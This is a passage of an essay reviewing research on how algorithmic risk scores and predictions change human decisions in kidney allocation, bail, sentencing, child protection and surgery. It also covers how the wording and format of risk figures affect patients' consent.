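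The defence can justify giving less weight to a fact only if that fact seemed to predict a good outcome. Living donors have to pass strict health checks, so a participant might have favoured a past donor partly because he was likely to do well. She no longer needs that reason once she has a prediction. But if she also thought he deserved something in return for giving away a kidney, the prediction doesn't weaken that reason. It also doesn't weaken the reason for counting waiting time, which is that people should take their turn.

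A forecast of survival after a transplant does not even cover everything that matters to someone who cares only about total benefit. The benefit is the difference that the kidney makes:

benefit = (chance of survival with the transplant) − (chance of survival without it).

If both patients have an 85% chance of a good outcome with the transplant, but Anna has an 80% chance without it and Ben only 60%, the kidney adds 5 percentage points for Anna and 25 for Ben. Disease stage is evidence about a patient's chance without the transplant, which the screen did not show. A worker who ignored disease stage because the prediction "already included" it would have discarded information about how much the kidney would help.

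Workers in the first experiment also could not tell which facts the prediction used. A hospital could tell its committee, for example, that a model used age and disease stage but not past donation. The committee would then know which facts it might be counting twice, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give the worst-off patient's claim.

### A focus on outcomes that lasts

Seeing predictions may also change how people decide later cases. In another online experiment, participants chose which of two homeless households should get transitional housing, which offers stable accommodation and support for an extended period. The other would go to an emergency shelter. A machine-learning model had estimated each household's chance of needing help again within two years under each arrangement.

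In the last task, all participants saw only the model's predictions (low, medium or high) for each household and each service. Some had already seen such predictions in earlier tasks, and others had not. Of the 179 people who had no instructions about whom to favour, 94 mostly chose the household likely to do better in transitional housing, and 67 mostly chose the household likely to do worse in a shelter. Nearly two-thirds of those who had seen predictions before took the first approach, compared with about one-third of the others.

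This is better evidence than the kidney experiment that the weight people give to moral considerations changed. Everyone had the same predictions when they chose, so different beliefs about the households are unlikely to explain the gap. Earlier exposure seems to have made a good result count for more and need count for less. But participants might have guessed from the earlier tasks that the researchers wanted them to think about results. A caseworker whose employer installs a prediction tool could similarly guess that her employer wants her to think about results.

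### Better estimates, different decisions

Researchers who study courts also have difficulty telling whether a prediction changes what people believe or how much weight they give it. In 2014 the law professor Sonja Starr gave 83 law students a simulated sentencing task. A risk score led them to give a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. They may have given risk more weight after seeing the score, or they may only have changed their minds about how risky each defendant was.

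Green and Chen (2021) tried to tell these explanations apart in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, a study of 2,140 American Mechanical Turk workers. Of these, 1,040 considered whether to release defendants before trial, and 1,100 considered whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Both decisions require weighing risk against another moral consideration. Detention prevents some crimes and missed court dates but takes away the liberty of someone who has not been convicted. Refusing risky loans avoids defaults but excludes the low-income applicants the programme exists to help.

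Green and Chen trained one model on real records from 47,141 defendants and another on real records from 45,218 loans. Half of the participants saw the relevant model's prediction, rounded to the nearest 10%, and the other half did not. The models gave no recommendations. Within each half, about three-quarters of the participants made yes-or-no decisions about 30 people, and the rest estimated the risk for 40 people and could earn up to an extra dollar for accuracy.

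Green and Chen had different people estimate the risks and make the decisions, because asking people to estimate a risk before deciding would make them think about risk, which was the effect the study was meant to measure. They averaged about 18 people's estimates for each defendant and used the result as the risk that the deciders perceived. They could then compare decisions made with and without the score at the same level of perceived risk.

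The score made participants' estimates more accurate in both settings, from 0.72 to 0.75 for defendants and from 0.75 to 0.83 for loans, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average estimate of default risk fell from 38.5% to 24.3%, but participants did not reject fewer loan applications. They rejected 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The fitted model gives these chances of an unfavourable decision:

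| Perceived risk | Detention, no score | Detention, with score | Loan rejection, no score | Loan rejection, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| 70% | 81.0% | 89.8% | 50.8% | 75.3% |

The score made participants' decisions about defendants more sensitive to perceived risk. Each extra 10 percentage points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention (the chance of detention divided by the chance of release) by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. The level of risk at which participants were as likely to detain as to release stayed at about 45%. For loans, the equivalent level fell from just under 70% to about 53%. Under the hip patient's rule, where the threshold is B/H, this drop is like counting a default about a third more heavily.

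Green and Chen then simulated decisions about several thousand other people to separate the score's effect on participants' estimates from its effect on how they used those estimates. For loans, better estimates alone would have cut the rejection rate from 22.2% to 14.9%, but the change in decision-making raised it to 23.2%. For defendants, the change in decision-making lowered the detention rate by 4.9 percentage points for white people and 3.0 for Black people, so the racial gap grew from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Participants thought that Black defendants were riskier on average, so a steeper response to risk reduced detention less for Black defendants.

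The participants did not seem to notice the shift. When Green and Chen asked them to divide 100 points among four aims of pretrial decisions, those who had seen the score gave 29.9 points to incapacitation (keeping dangerous people off the streets), and the others gave it 30.9. Those who had seen the score even expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. Participants who were unaware of the shift could not have considered whether they endorsed it.

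Green and Chen call their results the first direct evidence that risk scores can change how people balance risk against other aims. This assumes that the people who made decisions perceived the same risks as the people who estimated them. But only those making estimates could earn money for accuracy, so they may have paid more attention to the score. If those making decisions mostly ignored it, they would have kept thinking that loan applicants were fairly risky, which would explain why the rejection rate stayed at about 22%.

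Green and Chen reply that when participants saw the score, almost half of the applicants whose estimated risk fell were rejected more often. They think it implausible that the score would make estimators see an applicant as less risky and deciders see the same applicant as more risky. This reply is weak because each applicant received only about 40 decisions with the score and 40 without it. With so few decisions, chance alone would raise many applicants' rejection rates and lower many others.

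The result for defendants has a similar problem. A previous missed court date raised people's risk estimates by about 28 percentage points when they didn't see the score and about 20 when they did. Deciders who saw the score but still had the larger difference in mind would look more sensitive to risk than they were. Asking deciders for their own estimates after their last decision would help show whether this happened. People might adjust those estimates to fit their decisions, but Shou and Song found little sign of this in trolley-style dilemmas.

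Green and Chen also considered whether the score had only made people more certain of their estimates. That could explain the steeper response for defendants, but it doesn't fit the loan results well, because people who become more certain that an applicant is safe should be less likely to reject him. In the fitted model, rejections roughly doubled with the score even for applicants with no perceived risk, though only from 1.6% to 3.2%. Participants who saw the score also didn't report more confidence. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that more accurate estimates don't always lead to the decisions one would expect from them, but weaker evidence that people gave risk more weight.

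### Poverty as an excuse and as a warning

Judges, unlike Mechanical Turk workers, have sworn to apply the law. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, asked 340 judges with sentencing experience to sentence a fictional man convicted of a drug offence to probation, jail or prison. Each judge read one of four versions of the case. The man was either a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree, and the file either included or omitted risk information. The facts were otherwise the same.

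A digest of the study, Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, gives the chance that judges would send him to jail or prison:

| | Poorer defendant | More affluent defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Without risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| With risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% |

Without the risk information, the poorer man was about 14 percentage points less likely than the richer man to go to jail or prison, but with it he was about 17 points more likely. The average for the two men was about 53% either way, so a researcher who looked only at the overall incarceration rate would have concluded that the information had no effect.

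Skeem and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that judges consider both how much a defendant is to blame and how likely he is to offend again. In a survey they mention, eight in ten judges thought that both should count. A judge may blame a poor man less because he had fewer chances in life, but may also think him more likely to return to crime. Skeem and colleagues suggest that the risk information drew attention to the chance of reoffending, and so turned poverty from a reason for leniency into a reason for prison.

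The summary defence does not work here. Both defendants had the same risk information. A judge who took it as a summary of everything relevant to reoffending would stop using poverty as a clue to risk. Poverty would then matter only as a reason for leniency, so the poorer man's advantage should have grown.

Instead it became a disadvantage. According to the researchers, stereotypes may have led judges to read the same score as a sign of greater danger when the defendant was poor. That would be a change in belief, and a mistaken one if the score was equally well calibrated for rich and poor. But judges might have drawn the same conclusion about both men's risk and cared less about blame. Sentences alone cannot show which happened. A court could address the first problem by telling judges that the score means the same thing for both defendants, and the second by reminding them that blame still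 counts.

The researchers chose a case in which the law allowed either probation or prison because improper considerations have the most room to influence a judge in such cases. They warn that the effect may be smaller in real courtrooms, where judges meet the defendant and read a much fuller file, and that it may not extend to other crimes or to low-risk defendants. Risk scores do not always widen gaps between groups outside the laboratory. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, a 2026 evaluation of 4,752 child-protection referrals, found no evidence that giving supervisors a score increased racial disparities.

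## What judges, caseworkers and surgeons do with risk scores

Most participants in the experiments so far were members of the public judging imaginary cases. Professionals have training and colleagues, as well as careers to protect, and they often know facts about a case that a model's data leave out. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on tools used in criminal courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. They concluded that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

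Simulations had predicted much larger gains. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) calculated that if an algorithm made bail decisions, a court could cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without more crime. These estimates assume that the algorithm makes the decision, but in practice a judge does and may ignore the algorithm.

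Some studies report sizeable changes. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) pooled 22 observational studies and found that risk tools lowered the odds of incarceration by 37%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this a small reduction, but it would lower a 50% incarceration rate to about 39%. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, which is a stronger reason to doubt the result. For instance, a court that adopts a risk tool may already be trying to jail fewer people and would have done so without the tool.

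### A randomised trial in one courtroom

Imai and colleagues avoided that problem with the first randomised field trial of risk scores in court, which covered 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a randomly chosen group of cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine risk factors and recommends how strict the bail conditions should be. The judge followed the recommendation about 70% of the time, but made about as many mistakes with the tool as without it, whether by being lenient with people who went on to offend or harsh with people who would not have.

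The 70% figure may overstate the tool's influence, because a judge who never saw the tool might have made the same decision in most of those cases. The comparison with the other cases is the better guide, and it shows no significant difference in errors. The trial can't show whether the judge's beliefs changed, because nobody asked for the judge's own risk estimates. It also tested the score and the recommendation together, and with only one judge.

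Ignoring the tool may have been sensible. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the trial and found that following the tool's recommendations would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did.

A judge who departs from a score may disagree about the risk, or may accept it and care more about something else. The decision alone does not reveal what else the judge was trying to achieve, which researchers call the omitted payoff problem. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 bail judges and found some whose departures from the algorithm led to better results than following it. Those judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances, which suggests that they had noticed real signs of danger. Less successful judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address is a weak predictor of misconduct before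 trial. Both groups apparently departed from the algorithm partly because they disagreed with it about the risk.

### Leniency for the young

Judges in Virginia departed from a risk score for a moral reason. In the early 2000s, the state added the score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants who scored just low enough to be recommended for an alternative to incarceration with those who just missed the cutoff. Those who received the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. People on either side of the cutoff pose nearly the same risk, so the recommendation probably caused these differences. Still, judges followed fewer than half of these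 recommendations.

Stevenson and Doleac also estimated the policy's overall effect by comparing eligible and ineligible defendants before and after it began. People with low scores got shorter sentences and people with high scores got longer ones, so total incarceration stayed about the same. Reoffending should have fallen if the scores had corrected judges' mistakes about who was dangerous, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did.

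Age is part of the explanation. Young people commit more crime, so they get high scores. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame. Youth therefore counts both for and against a defendant, much as poverty did in Skeem and colleagues' sentencing experiment. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the policy raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their relative sentence length by 12%. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 points and 53%.

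The judges were often lenient with these defendants despite evidence that they were high-risk, so the score did not stop judges from giving weight to youth. The 4-point rise is harder to interpret. Some judges may have learned that young offenders were riskier than they had thought, while others may have started to care more about risk. Sentencing records cannot be used to distinguish these explanations because they do not contain the judges' own risk estimates.

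Judges may also have learned little from the scores. Even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac's predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. This may be why judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Judges did not always use their discretion to protect vulnerable defendants. The researchers found no evidence that the policy changed racial disparities statewide. But in the courts that responded most to the scores, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants, partly because judges were more often lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

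### Recommendations and blame

A 2011 change in Kentucky law makes it possible to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied about 131,000 bail decisions made in the state between March 2011 and June 2013. A court officer scored each defendant from 0 to 24 on a checklist, then told the judge by phone whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). In June 2011, the new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, while the scoring method stayed the same.

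With the recommendation, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. Decisions about high-risk defendants, for whom judges got no recommendation, hardly changed. Judges already had the risk levels, so the recommendation must have done more than tell them about risk.

Albright also looked at defendants close to the cutoff. After the law took effect, defendants just below 14 points were 13.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above. Some of that gap came from the word "moderate" and from differences in criminal record, which had already produced a gap of 6.1 points before the law. The effect of the recommendation is what remains:

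13.7 − 6.1 = 7.6 percentage points.

That is almost half of the 16% rate among defendants who scored 14. But the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some may have ignored before. Albright estimates that judges had used them in about 81% of cases, and adjusting for this lowers the effect to 6.2 points.

Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges' reputations. A judge who releases someone without bail can expect public anger if that person commits a violent crime. If the legislature recommended the release, it takes some of the blame.

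A version of the hip patient's rule shows how this could change decisions. Let D be the expected cost to the judge of being harsh, and M the cost to the judge if a person who got lenient bail commits a crime. The judge should be lenient when the probability of a crime is below

p* = D / M.

Suppose D = 1 and M = 5, so the threshold is 20%. A defendant with a 25% risk has to post money. If the recommendation shifts enough of the blame to reduce M to 3, the threshold rises to about 33% and the same defendant goes free. The judge's incentives, meaning the personal consequences of each decision, have changed, but the judge's estimate of risk has not, and the judge may think crime is just as bad as before. Changing incentives is therefore a third way an AI adviser can alter a moral choice, besides belief change and weight change.

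Albright infers this motive from the pattern of decisions. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought they should defer to the legislature, which would be closer to weight change. Others may have wanted to avoid the effort of overriding it, although that took only a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk". Judges in New York have said publicly that they released people only because the law forced them to, which supports Albright's view.

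Stevenson and Doleac came to a similar idea by studying Virginia, which also introduced a risk score for sex offenders. The score could only authorise longer sentences, for those who scored high, yet sentences for sex offenders fell on average. The tool ranked offenders without giving percentages, so it could not have taught judges that these offenders were less dangerous than they had believed. In interviews, many judges said they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have. A low score may have protected them by serving as a second opinion. The researchers call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s.

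The Kentucky legislature also had to decide how much risk was acceptable. Before the law, judges had released 32% of defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that a cutoff of 4 points would have matched that rate, but the legislature chose 14, and so recommended leniency for 90% of cases. A judge who saw only the recommendation could easily have mistaken this political choice for a finding about risk.

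Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same risk scores, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants responded to it less. Albright suggests that those judges expected less protection from political blame.

### Middling scores and extreme ones

Caseworkers who screen reports of child abuse often receive a risk score without any recommendation. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams decided which of 207 reports to investigate. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a score from 1 to 20 that reflected the child's risk of being taken from home within two years. They had instructions to discuss the report before looking at the score.

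The caseworkers accepted scores that matched their opinion and usually explained away those that didn't. They said that the model relied too much on a family's history or, correctly, that it didn't take the new report into account. Mid-range scores frustrated them. "That's a very neutral number for me," one said of a 12. They paid more attention to very high and very low scores, but the researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision.

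In one of those cases, a team had decided not to investigate possible physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a member pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uncomfortable about taking no action on an allegation of sexual abuse. The scores may have made either team think abuse was more likely, or made it less willing to risk missing abuse. Incentives can matter too, since another team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision "because of the score".

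The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who were later removed from home, but the caseworkers discussed only the score. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and those who scored 20 had a 35% chance. With a similar tool elsewhere in Colorado, a score of 15 out of 20 meant a 14% chance, though it sounds alarming. A team can use the score to judge which of two children is at greater risk, but it needs the probability to weigh the harm of missing abuse against the harm of an unnecessary investigation.

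Transcripts are good evidence of the reasons people give, but people do not always know or admit what influenced them. The caseworkers also knew researchers were filming them. They had usually formed an opinion before they saw the score, so a county that displayed the score first might get different results.

Larger trials have found somewhat bigger effects, mostly in high-risk cases. In a randomised trial in the same county, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025) found that workers with access to the scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and treated low-risk ones much as before. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that the workers feared missing a dangerous case. In Northampton County, where supervisors rather than screening teams saw the scores, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports more foster-care placements and more services for the children with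 the highest predicted risk, followed by fewer new reports of maltreatment. It found little change in decisions about lower-risk children.

According to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), less experienced workers on a child-abuse hotline made decisions closer to the risk scores than did senior colleagues who had done the job before the tool arrived. The newer workers may have trusted the scores more, or had less knowledge of their own to weigh against them.

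### A score that directs attention elsewhere

A score can also affect decisions without making people investigate high-scoring cases more often. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 children in another large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. The teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for about half of the families, chosen at random, and recorded doing so in at least 73% of those cases.

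The overall rate of investigation did not change, and workers with the tool did not investigate high-scoring children more often. But children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect also improved, and the evidence for that improvement is a little stronger.

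Grimon and Mills think the workers chose better among families with similar scores. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate later had fewer of these hospital visits if they were in the group with scores. In that group, investigators also found injuries more often on the children they visited. The score summarised a family's history, which may have freed workers to consider what was new in the latest report. Their notes contained more words about timing, such as "new" and "prior", and more about siblings and custody.

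If so, the effect was roughly the opposite of the one in Narayanan and colleagues' kidney experiment, where participants gave less weight to the other facts after seeing a prediction. The difference could be due to the social workers' training, which explained what the score left out, or to the requirement that they agree on a decision as a group. But notes are an imperfect record of what people were thinking, and Grimon and Mills accept that the tool may have worked partly as a general reminder to be careful.

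The workers may also have had a good reason not to investigate more of the highest-scoring children. Investigators had already visited 30% of the children with the top score during the previous year, and another visit might not have helped. As with the kidney, a high risk doesn't show how much acting on it would help.

The score may have corrected a mistaken belief about low-scoring Black children. Teams investigated them far more often than other low-scoring children when they didn't have the score, but at similar rates when they did. The sample included only 170 Black children, so this result is tentative.

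An early abstract about the trial, in the American Economic Association's *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024), reported that workers with the tool became less likely to investigate high-risk children and more likely to investigate low-risk ones. Grimon and Mills later traced this effect to 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow teams that did not use the tool. When they excluded those children, the effect disappeared.

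### Surgeons who changed their estimates but not their advice

Court and child-protection records seldom show what the decision-makers believed about the risk. In *Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making* (2016), Sacks and colleagues asked 779 surgeons directly, using four written cases in which the best treatment was uncertain. The surgeons estimated the risks and benefits of operating and of not operating, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend an operation. A randomly chosen half also saw a risk calculator's figure for the chance of death or a serious complication from surgery.

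| Case | Calculator's figure | Average estimate without calculator | Average estimate with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked blood supply to the gut | 25% | 64.6% | 43.7% |
| Bleeding in the gut | 38% | 53.4% | 47.7% |
| Obstructed small bowel | 14% | 17.5% | 13.6% |
| Appendicitis | 5% | 24.4% | 13.4% |

The calculator changed what surgeons believed. In the first and last cases, their average estimate moved about halfway to the calculator's figure. But average willingness to operate across all four cases was 3.7 out of 5 in both groups.

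Perhaps most surgeons' estimates stayed on the same side of their thresholds. A surgeon who would operate for appendicitis at any risk below 40% has no reason to change her advice when her estimate falls from 24% to 13%. This explanation is less convincing for the case of blocked blood supply. The estimate there fell by about 21 percentage points, and the researchers had chosen the case because the right treatment was unclear.

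Surgeons' advice also depends on what would happen without an operation. If a low risk estimate from the calculator persuaded them that a patient was stronger than they had thought, they may have become more hopeful about the patient's chances both with and without surgery, so their advice would change little. They may also have given the remaining risk more weight once they saw it as a number, as Green and Chen's participants seem to have done with loans. An average over four cases could hide changes in opposite directions.

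The trial used written cases, so it does not show what surgeons do with real patients. Even if the calculator's figure does not change a surgeon's advice, the surgeon may tell a patient with appendicitis that the risk is 13% rather than 24%, and the patient may accept a different level of risk than the surgeon would.

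## How risk numbers and their wording change consent

A lower risk figure usually changes how likely a patient thinks the harm is, or how much it worries her, before it changes her decision. Researchers have studied these perceptions far more than the decision itself. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed 161 articles, published up to 2020, on how laypeople respond to a health probability in different formats. They counted 282 findings on how likely or how worrying an outcome seemed, but only 67 on what people did or intended to do, mostly from people's own reports. The experiments predate today's AI advisers, but designers of chatbots and risk calculators have to choose among the same formats.

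### Words and numbers

Drug leaflets often call side effects "common", "uncommon" or "rare". In the European Union, these words officially mean 1% to 10%, 0.1% to 1%, and 0.01% to 0.1%, according to *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials*. Many readers imagine higher figures. Ancker and colleagues rated twelve findings about the official terms as highly credible. In all twelve, people who read the words thought the side effects more likely, or worried about them more, than people who read the matching numbers. *Words or numbers?*, a 2014 review of ten randomised trials by Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, had already found the same overestimation.

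Describing the risk of side effects in words rather than numbers also makes people less willing to take a drug. Words had a stronger effect on people's intentions in eight of the ten findings on this question. An experiment published by Berry and Hochhauser in 2006 comes closest to real consent, because it asked people whether they would join a drug trial. Some saw the risk of each side effect described only in words, and others also saw the official percentages. Those who saw only the words thought the side effects were more likely and were less inclined to take part.

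This looks mostly like a change in belief. Suppose the hip patient, who accepts any risk below 5%, reads that serious harm is "uncommon", takes this to mean about 8%, and refuses. If the form adds "0.1% to 1%", her estimate falls well below her threshold and she accepts, with a better understanding of the risk. A surgeon who wants her to agree and a surgeon who only wants her to understand would both add the number.

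That agreement depends on the harm being unlikely. Most of the evidence concerns small chances of side effects, and the effect can reverse with other words and larger probabilities. In one experiment that Ancker and colleagues describe, words made low probabilities seem higher than numbers did, but made high probabilities seem lower. A patient who learns that a "possible" complication has a 40% chance of occurring may well withdraw her consent.

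Many risk displays pair a number with a word, such as "5%" with "high risk." Ancker and colleagues found no consistent effect of combining verbal and numerical probabilities. Words that interpret the number may matter more. In one experiment, adding a label such as "normal" or "positive" to a test result pushed both the perceived probability and people's feelings about it further up or down, although the number stayed the same. A patient could reasonably take such a label as a sign that doctors would act on a figure of that size, but should not take it as evidence that the true risk is higher than the 5% shown.

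### Double the risk, or one more person in 10,000

Numbers can differ in their effects as much as words do. Imagine a patient choosing between two painkillers. Drug B works better than drug A, but it raises the risk of a stroke from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Her doctor could describe the difference in any of these ways:

| Format | What the patient reads |
|---|---|
| Relative risk | Drug B doubles the risk of a stroke |
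| Absolute difference | Drug B causes one more stroke per 10,000 people |
| Two rates | The risk is 1 in 10,000 with drug A and 2 in 10,000 with drug B |
| 1 in X | The risk is 1 in 10,000 with drug A and 1 in 5,000 with drug B |
| Chance of no stroke | 99.99% with drug A and 99.98% with drug B |

All five statements are true. To choose between the drugs, the patient can use a version of the hip patient's rule. Let b be the extra relief from drug B and H the harm of a stroke. She should take drug B when

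(0.0002 − 0.0001) × H < b,

that is, unless a stroke is more than 10,000 times as bad as the extra relief is good. "Doubles the risk" does not give her the 0.0001 that she needs. The same phrase would describe a rise from 10% to 20%, and then she should refuse drug B if a stroke is more than ten times as bad as the extra relief is good. A patient who hears only "double" has to guess the starting risk. If she guesses 1%, she will think that drug B causes one extra stroke for every 100 people, which is a hundred times too many.

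Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, collected 17 findings that compared relative figures with absolute ones. In 14 of them, the relative figure had a stronger effect on what people intended to do. In their example, people are more likely to choose a treatment if told it "reduces their risk by half" than if told it reduces the risk from 10% to 5%. Describing a harm as doubled would presumably deter people in the same way, though the reviewers' conclusion is about benefits.

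A wrong guess about the starting risk may not fully explain the effect, because the effect also appeared when people saw the relative figure alongside other statistics. Some of them could have worked out the absolute change, so the word "half" may have made the benefit feel more important without misleading them about its size. The experiments did not separate these explanations.

People can react differently to the same risk information when it is presented in different formats. In two experiments that Benda and colleagues describe, people worried less about a drug's side effects when they read the usual rate and the increase (say, 10 in 100, plus 3 more) than when they read the two totals (10 in 100 and 13 in 100). Readers of the totals may have blamed the drug for all 13 cases, when 10 of them would have happened anyway. If so, the first format corrects that mistake.

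People tend to find a risk larger and more worrying when it is written in the "1 in X" format, such as 1 in 10 rather than 10 in 100. Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence for this as strong, although six findings showed no difference. Perhaps people can more easily imagine being the one affected. Two of the three findings on intentions also showed a stronger effect from "1 in X". Percentages and rates such as 10 in 100 seem interchangeable.

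"1 in X" also makes comparison harder, because the bigger risk has the smaller number after the "in". A patient who reads "1 in 10,000" and "1 in 5,000" could easily mistake the riskier drug for the safer one. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues report in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* that people find it easier to calculate differences with rates that have the same denominator, such as 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000.

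Some people pay too little attention to a risk's denominator, the number after the "in". They may react more strongly to 20 in 1,000 than to 2 in 100, because 20 is more than 2. Psychologists call this denominator neglect. Yamagishi found it in a well-known pair of experiments, but later results are mixed, and Ancker and colleagues judge the evidence too inconsistent for a conclusion. In one of the better studies, larger denominators increased worry about two rare side effects but not about two more common ones.

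Pictures give clearer results. An icon array shows a 4% risk as 4 coloured figures among 96 white ones. If a designer leaves out the white figures, people think the risk is higher, probably because they don't see the people who will be fine. Without the white figures, safety improvements also look larger, and people become more willing to act on them or pay for them.

Software can show a risk to any number of decimal places. In one experiment, extra decimals made a risk seem higher, although the increase was not steady. People most trusted percentages with one decimal place or none. A calculator that shows 2.37% may therefore alarm patients more and be trusted less than one that shows 2%, even though the extra digits would rarely change what they should do.

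### Survival and death

Framing means presenting the same fact in different terms. Patients are more likely to choose a treatment after reading that 90% of people survive with it than after reading that 10% die. They are also more likely to choose it after reading that 90% of people have no side effects than after reading that 10% do. Ancker and colleagues call the evidence for both effects strong, though each rests on only a few findings about intentions.

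Framing changes how likely an outcome seems, but less reliably for harms than for benefits. In all eleven findings about benefits, such as a vaccine's effectiveness, people thought success was more likely when they read the chance of success rather than the chance of failure. For harms, four findings showed a similar effect and four showed none. In one vaccine experiment, the frame changed how effective people thought the vaccine was, but not whether they intended to have it.

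Framing can affect beliefs because many people who are told that 10% of patients die don't work out that 90% survive. Psychologists have proposed that people with high numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, are more likely to convert a figure into its other forms, so that both versions influence their decision. Less numerate patients depend more on the version they are given. If that is right, a hospital that uses one frame for everybody will most strongly steer the patients who are least able to check the arithmetic.

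Telling a patient the survival rate as well as the death rate would test whether she has misjudged the risk or changed how much weight she gives to death. Suppose she refuses an operation after reading "10% die", then accepts when the surgeon points out that 90% survive. She may have been treating the risk as larger than 10%, or she may have understood the figure but given death more weight because of the word "die". In either case, she changed her answer because of a fact she could have worked out from the first figure.

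The effect can reverse when a treatment improves the odds. According to Benda and colleagues, more people choose a therapy that "reduces the chance of death from 10% to 5%" than one that raises the chance of survival from 90% to 95%. The two sentences describe the same therapy. But the risk of death falls by half, while the chance of survival rises by only about 6% of its starting value:

(95 − 90) / 90 ≈ 0.056.

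People seem to respond to proportional change, as when a risk "doubles". So a developer who told a chatbot to always use hopeful language would not consistently push patients towards treatment. Saying "90% survive" would make an operation more attractive, but saying "survival rises from 90% to 95%" would make its advantage over a rival treatment look small.

### Ranges and disagreement

A calculator might show the hip patient a range of 1% to 4% instead of 2%. Ancker and colleagues found twelve comparisons between a single figure and a range or other display of uncertainty. In five, showing uncertainty made the outcome seem more likely or more worrying, and in the others it made no difference. The one finding on intentions showed no effect.

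A larger experiment tested the effects of ranges and of conflicting findings separately. In May 2020, when little was known about treating COVID-19, researchers in Australia asked 805 people to compare two imaginary treatments, each tested in two medical experiments. For one treatment, both experiments gave a figure of 50%. For the other, some participants read that both experiments gave a range of 35% to 65%, while others read that one experiment gave 35% and the other 65%. Half of the participants were told that the figures showed the share of patients who would "be cured", and half that they showed the share who would "remain ill". The two wordings describe the same prospects because all the figures are centred on 50%.

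Participants preferred the exact figure to the conflicting figures whether they read about cures or about people remaining ill. They also preferred it to the range when they read about cures, but when they read about people remaining ill, the difference was not statistically significant. The conflicting figures also reduced trust in the medical experiments more than the range did, and participants who read about people remaining ill trusted the experiments less overall.

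The researchers conclude that conflicting information and negative framing both reduce willingness to take a treatment. The first claim is sound if it means that people avoid a treatment with conflicting evidence when they have an alternative. The second is too strong, because participants rated which treatment they preferred and could not refuse both, so the study did not measure their overall willingness to be treated. Reading about patients who remained ill moved preferences towards the less certain treatment. The fall in trust is better evidence that negative wording has a drawback.

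Such conflicts will become more common as patients consult AI systems on their own. Suppose a surgeon's calculator puts the risk of a woman's operation at 2% and a chatbot puts it at 6%. She has good reason to trust both a little less, since they can't both be right about the same risk. The chatbot may have counted minor complications as well, and if the surgeon explains this, she can go back to using the 2%. Without that explanation, she may turn down an operation she would have accepted on either figure alone.

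### Personalised estimates

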